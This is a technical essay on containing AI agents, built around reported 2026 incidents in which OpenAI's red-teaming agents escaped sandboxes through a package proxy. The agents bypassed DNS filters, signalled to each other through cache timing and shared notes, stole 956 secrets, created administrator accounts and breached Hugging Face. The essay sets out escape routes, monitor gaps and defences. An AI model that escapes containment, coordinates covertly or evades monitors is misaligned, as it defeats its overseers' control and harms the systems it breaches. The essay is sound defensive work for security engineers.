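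With 2.5 million tokens (units of text a model processes) per attempt, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, although the paper gives 56% for Opus elsewhere. Many attempts cost about a dollar. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, no model solved the hardest tasks, which would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

That limit lasted about two months. Marchand and colleagues then tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the earlier budget, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five tries. In each of its 14 failed attempts, its attack had crashed the sandbox. The larger budget explains some of the improvement but not all of it, because three other new models with the same budget failed about twice as often.

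These rates suggest that a container with a known weakness won't hold a strong model for long. They are limited evidence about well-configured, fully patched containers, because the researchers planted the weaknesses and nobody was monitoring the agents. But real platforms also have known weaknesses. On July 19, agents at OpenAI used an already public Linux kernel flaw (CVE-2026-53362) to escape an Artifactory container and take control of its host. Marchand and colleagues relay advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

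The benchmark did not test escapes from virtual machines. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, from October 2026, reports that OpenAI's red-teaming agents, which it uses to attack its own defences, found ways out of the virtual machines it used. OpenAI reported and fixed flaws in several virtual machine products. Nobody has published how often such attempts succeed. A microVM is still the right default for untrusted code, but the rest of the design has to work after an agent escapes.

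### Two network rules under separate control

A network rule enforced inside the sandbox no longer protects anything once the agent controls the sandbox. *Steerability via constraints* therefore puts its rule in the host's kernel, where it applies to both containers and virtual machines. The agent can contact one port on the web proxy and very little else, and it cannot reach the private network. The rule holds even if the agent has full control inside its virtual machine, but an agent that has taken over the host can delete it.

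The operator needs another rule on equipment that the host cannot configure, such as the cluster's network gateway or the cloud provider's firewall. OpenAI now protects high-risk workloads this way, with one set of controls at the sandbox and an independent set at the cluster level.

The two rules help only if they fail for different reasons. A single typo can open both if they are generated from the same configuration file, and a single stolen credential can open both if it has permission to edit them. They should run on different software, with separate credentials, and each should block everything that its own list doesn't allow. Adding a legitimate destination then takes two changes, perhaps by two teams, but this should happen rarely if the list is short.

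The rules also have to cover every kind of traffic. The agent that got past OpenAI's DNS filter on September 20 could browse only an offline copy of the web, and the proxy blocked it when it tried to contact a live site. But the environment's DNS resolver could still reach the internet, and the agent used it to exchange questions and answers with a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI had announced its two-layer design in August, so either the design did not yet cover this run or both layers had missed DNS. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers and says either would have prevented the access.

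Filtering outbound traffic does not stop an attacker from creating a new way in. During the July 19 attack, agents obtained cloud credentials and used them to set up public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. This potentially exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI then blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers and began adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. The large cloud providers let a customer ban such changes across its whole organization, so that even the administrator of an account can't make them. The ban is only reliable if the credentials that can lift it are kept out of the research environment.

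### A restricted zone for proxies and loaders

Neither rule helps if it exempts the package proxy, as OpenAI's outbound controls did on July 9. A stronger virtual machine would not have blocked that route.

The remedy is to put supporting services in a separate network zone with stricter rules. Sandboxes may open connections to one port on the package server. The server may reply, but it may not open connections to anything, including the internet, the sandboxes, the cluster's management interface and the cloud metadata service. An attacker who takes complete control of the server still cannot contact the outside.

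New packages then have to arrive as snapshots from a separate download machine ("Package proxies as a way out of the sandbox"). That machine should write them to storage that the package server can read but not change. Agents can influence the download machine only by requesting additions to the list of approved packages, so a person or a strict program should review those requests. This setup adds a machine to maintain and delays new packages.

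Loaders need a zone too, but their hostile input comes from outside. The operator can start a new microVM for each upload, give it only that file, let it write one result in a format that can't contain code, and then destroy it. The network rules should let the microVM contact only the storage for that job, and its credentials should work only there ("What a compromised loading worker can reach"). The program that collects the result must handle it as untrusted, just like the original upload, because a compromised loader may have written it. Starting a microVM delays each file by up to a few seconds, which is tolerable for dataset previews that a server prepares in advance.

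The services in a zone should also have their own physical or virtual machines. When agents escaped from the Artifactory container on July 19, they moved from its host machine into the rest of the connected environment. They would have gained much less if that machine had run nothing else and held no credentials with wider access.

To review the finished design, an operator can go through the components and suppose that an attacker controls each one in turn:

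| Compromised component | What the attacker gains | What still blocks the way out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's container | Control of the microVM's own kernel | The microVM and both network rules |
| The microVM and its host | Every sandbox on that host, and the host's network rule | The cluster's network rule |
| The package server | The ability to serve altered packages and store messages between agents | The zone's rules, which allow no outgoing connections |
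| A loading worker | One upload and one result | The zone's rules and the job's narrow credentials |
| The machine that downloads packages | Internet access and influence over the next snapshot | No sandbox can contact it, and checksums kept elsewhere expose altered files |
| The cluster's firewall | Control of one of the two network rules | The rule on each host |

### Disconnecting the riskiest work

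Some work, such as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off, is dangerous enough to justify removing the network connection altogether. The operator copies in the task files, packages and reference material, checks them, and removes the network route before starting the agent. When the run ends, a separate program copies out the results as plain data.

OpenAI quickly adopted most of this design. On July 20, it required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM and at first denied all of them outbound access. It blocked access to Artifactory there and later removed it completely. It also deleted private network links to WebCache, its browsing service. Under the longer-term plan published in August, high-risk workloads must not have internet access, direct or through another service, except to a cached copy of web content where a specific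 workflow needs it.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September and extended this approach to them when training restarted on October 1. Engadget reports that these models now train without internet access and instead browse an "offline world" of stored web pages.

Disconnected agents may still be able to communicate with one another. OpenAI's red-teaming agents exchanged information by changing what was in a processor's cache, a small and very fast memory, and timing how long data took to load. In response, the company added checks for collaboration to its monitoring. Operators can also share less hardware between runs. On its Firecracker machines, Amazon turns off the feature that lets two tasks use one processor core at the same time. This reduces how many tasks each machine can handle and doesn't separate caches that several cores share. Giving each run its own machine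 would close this channel, but few operators would pay for that for ordinary work.

### How much a second control helps

A simple calculation shows why independence matters so much. The failure rates here are invented for illustration, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose that each control fails in 1 run in 1,000, and that an agent gets out only if every control fails in the same run. Let *p* be the chance that one control fails, *b* the share of failures that affect both controls at once, and *n* the number of runs:

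```
q = b*p + ((1 - b)*p)^2      chance that both controls fail in one run
P = 1 - (1 - q)^n            chance of at least one escape in n runs
```

The first part of *q* covers shared causes, such as a mistake in a file that configures both controls. The second part covers two unrelated failures that happen to coincide. With a single control, *q* is simply *p*. Over 100,000 runs, the results are:

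| Controls | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|
| One | Almost 100% (about 100 escapes expected) |
| Two, fully independent | About 10% |
| Two, with 1% of failures shared | About 67% |
| Three, with 1% of failures shared by all | About 63% |
| Two, with 0.1% of failures shared | About 18% |

When only 1% of failures are shared, they account for about ten times as much of the risk as independent failures that happen to coincide. Adding a third control then barely reduces the risk, because the shared failures affect it too. Finding and removing shared causes reduces it far more, so an operator with limited time should first look for credentials, configuration files and software that the existing controls have in common.

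Even the 67% is optimistic, because the formula treats runs as independent. It doesn't account for anything an agent leaves behind after getting past one control and failing at the next. At OpenAI, later agents used the notes, tools and keys that earlier ones had left on the package service.

Suppose instead that agents remember every success and that the operator doesn't notice. One agent will find a way past the first control after about 1,000 runs on average. Later agents then need to get past only the second control, which takes about another 1,000 runs. Two fully independent controls therefore last roughly 2,000 runs, and the chance of an escape within 100,000 runs rises from 10% to near certainty.

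Deleting all shared storage between runs removes part of this memory, but not what a model learns in training, which at OpenAI may have included attacking the proxy. The operator also has to treat the failure of one control as an emergency, even if the other one held, and repair it before starting more runs.

The failure rate also varies. Marchand and colleagues found that models escaped containers steadily more often as they were given more tokens. A control that has held through thousands of short runs may do much worse in long ones, or against a newer model.

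### What researchers give up

OpenAI says that live internet access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". That seems right for ExploitGym, because its tasks were fixed and OpenAI could have worked out in advance which packages they needed.

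The packages an agent will need are harder to predict in open-ended work. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,833 sessions in which agents wrote and ran code step by step. In 30.8% of them, the agent imported new packages after its first step, usually because an earlier result had changed its plan. An operator who installs only what the first step needs and then disconnects the sandbox would interrupt many of those sessions.

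A broad offline package collection would probably cover most of the agents' needs, because those needs overlap heavily. Sivaraman and colleagues grouped similar scripts and found that one bundle, built around the data-analysis libraries NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn, was the best starting point for 83% of the 9,325 scripts in the main groups. Many scripts used a combination of packages that no other script used, but one package server can supply any combination of the packages it holds. The study leaned towards data science, so agents that repair arbitrary software would need a larger collection. A large collection doesn't have to make sandboxes slow. In their tests, importing a major library from a big shared image took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds, and starting from a saved memory state with the library already loaded took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds.

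Cutting off the network can also make agents behave worse, as in the May 8 attack on OpenAI's proxy. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that was missing from its sandbox and left a note on the proxy asking other agents to upload it. The agent that got past the DNS filter in September had been searching an offline copy of the web without finding its answer. An operator who removes the network without checking the tasks will make more of them impossible, and more agents will look for a way out. Before a run, someone should confirm that each task can be completed with the material in the sandbox. The agent should also have an approved way to report a missing file and stop, and doing so should not score worse than cheating.

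Browsing is harder to replace than packages. Stored pages go out of date, and a static copy cannot show how an agent would handle a live booking site or a changing conversation. For work that depends on live pages, the operator can grant access case by case in a separate environment, as OpenAI's plan allows, and keep hacking tests and models with reduced safeguards out of that environment. If a project needs both live pages and a disconnected sandbox, one agent can browse and write plain-text notes for another agent to use in the sandbox. The notes may contain hidden instructions from a hostile web page, so the sandbox must be able to hold an agent that follows them.

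## Testing, patching, detection and shutdown

A second control helps only if somebody notices that the first has failed and stops the agents before they get past both. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19, 2026, and staff traced all three to real attacks. But the agents kept running after the June alert, and OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations two days after the July 5 alert. After the July 19 alert, the agents had more than five hours to attack OpenAI's own systems.

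### The alerts OpenAI had

The June 27 alert was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find which services respond. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't give its reasons. One difficulty is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking. But each agent had an assigned target, so OpenAI could have distinguished attacks on that target from attacks on anything else. A rule that pauses a run whenever an agent probes a system other than its target would have stopped this run, without anyone having to judge how dangerous the agents were.

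Around May 26, before the June responders noticed a problem, another team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. If a workload that should have no internet access gets it, it has already broken its boundary, and that is enough reason to stop it.

The July 5 alert followed an outage. Responders found an unauthorized user, unauthorized repositories and plugins that could run commands, and concluded that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took the server offline that day. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. The cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

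OpenAI should have had a rule that a workload that takes over a service does not get the same access back when it restarts. Requiring a fix before the restart would not have been enough, because OpenAI had already blocked the flaw it knew about. In this case, the evaluations could have resumed with a package server that had no internet connection.

Information was also lost between the two alerts. OpenAI says that in early July its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board, which responders had found on June 27. They would have known if a second alert from the same evaluation had automatically gone to them with the record of the first.

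On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from Artifactory roles. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In between, agents stole access tokens and read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. They also gained root access to a host machine and created another administrator account. A rule to suspend a workload before investigating it would probably have prevented most of this.

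All three alerts came on a weekend, the last just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco. OpenAI doesn't say whether staffing affected its response, but an automatic pause would work at any hour.

Pausing a run disrupts research, and staff who do it ten times over false alarms will come under pressure to stop. Still, if a breach would do a thousand times as much harm as an interrupted run, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.1%. Operators can reduce the disruption by saving the run's state so that it can resume later, which also preserves evidence.

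Outsiders have examined little of this history. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. CrowdStrike, a security company hired by OpenAI's lawyers, helped validate key findings, but only OpenAI has given a public account of the May and June warnings.

### How Hugging Face found and reconstructed the attack

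Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security logs and alerts and pick out likely attacks. In its July 16 disclosure, the company credited this system with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion.

According to noze, the later technical timeline showed that several tools had produced signals during the attack, but nothing connected them in time or raised their severity. This is consistent with the earlier account if the signals were connected late. Dubach notes that the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

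OpenAI took much longer, nearly eight weeks from the first sighting in May to the shutdown on July 19. Hugging Face's main problem was that nobody had put its signals together. OpenAI's responders understood a good part of what was happening on June 27 but let it continue, so better detection would not have fixed OpenAI's main problem. Hugging Face also had an easier decision, since it had no reason to keep an intruder's work running.

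After the attack, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. It first tried commercial models (Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze), but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. By its own estimate, it did in hours what would normally take days.

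The agents had split their data into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it. noze reports that searching the logs without decoding the data found only 25% of the exposed secrets. A company that relied on such a search to decide which credentials to replace would have left the other three quarters working.

Hugging Face was also lucky to recover some of the attacker's records. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside container the agents had used as a base. Most victims can't expect to get such records, so they need their own logs of processes, network connections and API requests, stored where a compromised worker can't alter them.

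The SANS Internet Storm Center advises defenders not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material. An operator can test a self-hosted model in advance by adding known events to the logs of an old incident and checking how many the model finds. The model's conclusions also need checking. Hjalmar Wijk of METR told The Indian Express that the AI analysis in his investigation was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and was "very credulous".

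### Signals specific to loaders and proxies

Loaders and package proxies do a narrow range of things, so unusual behavior is easier to spot in them than on a developer's laptop. Elastic recommends alerting on outcomes, such as a worker starting a shell or collecting credentials, whatever technique the attacker used. Elastic sells detection software and demonstrated it on a replay of the attack with mock data, so the demonstration doesn't establish how well its rules would have worked at Hugging Face. Alerting on outcomes is still sound, because an attacker can change a payload more easily than do without credentials.

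The table applies this principle to the components that failed in 2026. The innocent causes and responses are suggestions.

| Component | Signal | Possible innocent cause | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading worker | It starts a shell or a download program | A conversion tool that runs as a separate program | Stop the worker and quarantine the upload |
| Loading worker | It opens the file that holds its own environment variables, or any other file unrelated to the job | A monitoring program or a library's settings file | Stop the worker and replace its credentials |
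| Loading worker | It requests node credentials, Kubernetes Secrets or new tokens | Almost none, if its role is empty | Isolate the node |
| Package proxy | It contacts an unlisted host or an internal address | A registry has moved its downloads | Block the connection and pause the run that caused it |
| Package proxy | A sandbox creates a file or folder on it | A badly configured installer | Pause the run |
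| Package proxy | A new administrator account or plugin appears | Planned maintenance | Take the server offline until someone accounts for the change |
| Image cache | An image's digest no longer matches the recorded one | The publisher has reused a tag for a new version | Refuse the image and check with the publisher's registry |

The first signal would have missed the start of the Hugging Face intrusion, because the first malicious dataset only made the worker read files. An alert on environment variable reads could have caught the intrusion about eleven and a half hours before any agent ran a command there. Rapid7, another security company, also recommends watching for dataset jobs that unexpectedly read environment variables, metadata services or secret stores.

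At OpenAI, the signals about writes and administrators would have appeared early. According to OpenAI, agents wrote their first known file to Artifactory on April 20, five weeks before agents first reached the internet through it. Agents created administrator accounts on June 26, nine days before responders found an unauthorized user.

Blocked attempts also deserve attention, because a blocked request means that the control worked once and that something may be testing it. The three attempts that failed on the rebuilt server on July 6 came about 35 hours before the first success.

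A firewall outside the proxy should log the proxy's connections, since an attacker who controls the proxy can falsify its own logs. An alert should fire when the proxy connects to a destination that isn't on a list of expected ones. Many security tools rate domains by reputation instead, and noze points out that this would not have flagged the agents' traffic, which went through well-regarded public services.

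Operators can add tripwires, as OpenAI is now doing. A common kind is a decoy credential that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it is almost certainly an attack. Agents that collect every key they find seem likely to try one, but a cautious agent might recognize the decoy. An agent that does use a decoy also already has access to somewhere it shouldn't.

### From an alert to a shutdown

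Under its new process, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. If the paged staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

The important change is that a run now pauses unless someone is convinced that it can continue, whereas on June 27 someone had to be convinced to stop it. On July 19, the new default would have paused the run by 13:03 even if it took the full hour, an hour and 40 minutes before the token theft that OpenAI records at 14:43.

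A one-hour response is too slow for some attacks. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the worker disclosed them. For signals with few innocent causes, such as a worker reading its own environment file, software should stop the process immediately and a person should review the decision later.

The alerts will come partly from monitors that read the models' private reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says its current system would have paged staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents stated their aims openly, but OpenAI tested the claim in hindsight. Agents had also been back on the internet for three days by the time of the breach, so the warning could still have come after the escape. Reasoning monitors are most useful alongside network alerts, which don't depend on what a model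 writes.

The people on call also need the authority to stop a run. OpenAI plans to define who may pause or restart the work and which behaviors require escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents.

Stopping every workload can be hard. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on July 19 and reported on July 23 that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models behind most of the attack. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version that was still in use. It is now building tools to halt work by type of workload, agent or evaluation. These tools need a complete inventory of what is running, and a drill is the safest way to check that it is complete.

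Ending the agents' processes does not remove their access. Responders at OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. A sensible shutdown order is to cut the affected machines' network access using controls outside those machines, suspend the runs, save the evidence, revoke every credential and signing key the agents could have read, and rebuild the shared services.

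### Was patching speed the deciding factor?

JFrog argues that the speed of fixing flaws is now "the leading security factor". In an August 5 update, it said OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". The dates make it doubtful that patching contained the agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | OpenAI reports the token flaw to JFrog | 0 |
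| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt server | 2 |
| July 9 | Agents exploit a flaw in the image cache | 3 |
| July 13 | Agents exploit a flaw in Ruby package handling | 7 |
| July 27 | JFrog publishes fixes for several flaws, including the Ruby one | 21 |
| August 12 | JFrog publishes a fix for the image-cache flaw | 37 |

JFrog doesn't say which event it counts as the first. If it means the July 5 discovery, OpenAI was "fully patched" by July 7, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, so the patch can only have covered flaws that somebody had already reported. If JFrog means the July 19 alert, the patch hardly mattered, because OpenAI cut the research environment off from Artifactory the next day.

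JFrog made the claim a week before it publicly released the version with the image-cache fix. OpenAI may have received fixes early, since the companies tested patches together, but nobody outside the two companies can confirm that. JFrog may also have fixed the token flaw before July 27, because it lists an earlier version for that fix.

JFrog wrote that a vendor who delays fixing a reported flaw for weeks gives "a gift to attackers". It released its own public fixes on July 27, three weeks after OpenAI's first report. That is quick compared with the 90 days researchers often allow before publishing a flaw, and JFrog had to update six branches. But even instant fixes for every reported flaw would not have stopped the agents, because they moved on to unreported ones.

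Speed matters much more for JFrog's other customers because they face attackers who read the advisories. Attacks on Artifactory's critical August flaw began within days of the fix ("Package proxies as a way out of the sandbox"), so an operator should install such fixes within hours or days. JFrog doesn't rely on speed alone either, and says in the same post that agents "require extra layers of defense".

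Operators can respond faster than any vendor by switching off the vulnerable service. This is easier if work can continue without it. A platform with a stored package snapshot can leave its live proxy offline for a week, but if every run needs the proxy, operators will want it back the same evening.

### Testing the controls before an agent does

The newsletter tl;dr sec summarizes a framework that treats a failed security control as seriously as a breach, because a broken control looks the same as a working one until something tests it. The framework recommends injecting artificial events to find these failures.

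An agent platform can run a small test program in a sandbox with the same settings as the agents. Every hour, the program tries to contact an unlisted site, look up an outside name, write to the package server and request node credentials. Every attempt should fail and trigger an alert. If an attempt fails without an alert, the access controls worked but the monitoring is broken.

The program should also run after every configuration change, since OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes can together create a security gap. The program tests only what its author thought of, so OpenAI is also developing agents that continuously look for new ways to break its rules.

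Fuzzing looks for unknown flaws in parsers. A fuzzer makes many small changes to valid files, gives each changed file to the parser and records which ones cause a failure. Better fuzzers keep any file that makes the parser run code it hadn't run before and change that file further, so they gradually reach parts of the parser that random changes alone would rarely reach.

A fuzzer can find only the flaws that trigger a failure it is set up to detect. An over-read like the one in Hugging Face's worker often doesn't crash a program, so a fuzzer needs a memory checker that stops the parser at the first invalid read.

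Ordinary fuzzing would probably have missed the HDF5 external-storage flaw, because the library was behaving as documented. A test can find such flaws only if it fails whenever the loader opens a file outside the upload or makes a network connection. The starting files should cover every feature of the format, because random changes are unlikely to produce a valid reference to another file.

A similar test would suit package proxies. Artifactory's image-cache flaw arose because the server interpreted one request in two ways. A fuzzer can generate unusual requests and check whether the proxy stores each result under the same name it requested from the registry. Any difference is a possible cache-poisoning flaw, even if nothing crashes.

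Language models can also find flaws by reading code and testing their own theories. The Artifactory flaws that OpenAI's models and Claude helped to find in 2026 leave little doubt about this, and JFrog calls such models "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines". The findings are weaker evidence that defenders will find flaws first, because OpenAI's agents used several of the flaws before JFrog could fix them, and everyone running the software still had to install the fixes.

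Cost may limit who can do this. JFrog says the full chain of events took 3 million GPU-hours, which few operators could afford, but that figure presumably includes hundreds of agents working on impossible tasks, so it is a poor estimate of what a focused search would cost. An operator can limit the search to the loaders and proxies that untrusted code can reach, with the features and settings in use, and require the model to supply a test that reproduces each flaw before a person investigates it.

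A model that searches for flaws in a package proxy does much the same work as the agents that escaped from OpenAI, so it should test a copy of the software in a disconnected environment.
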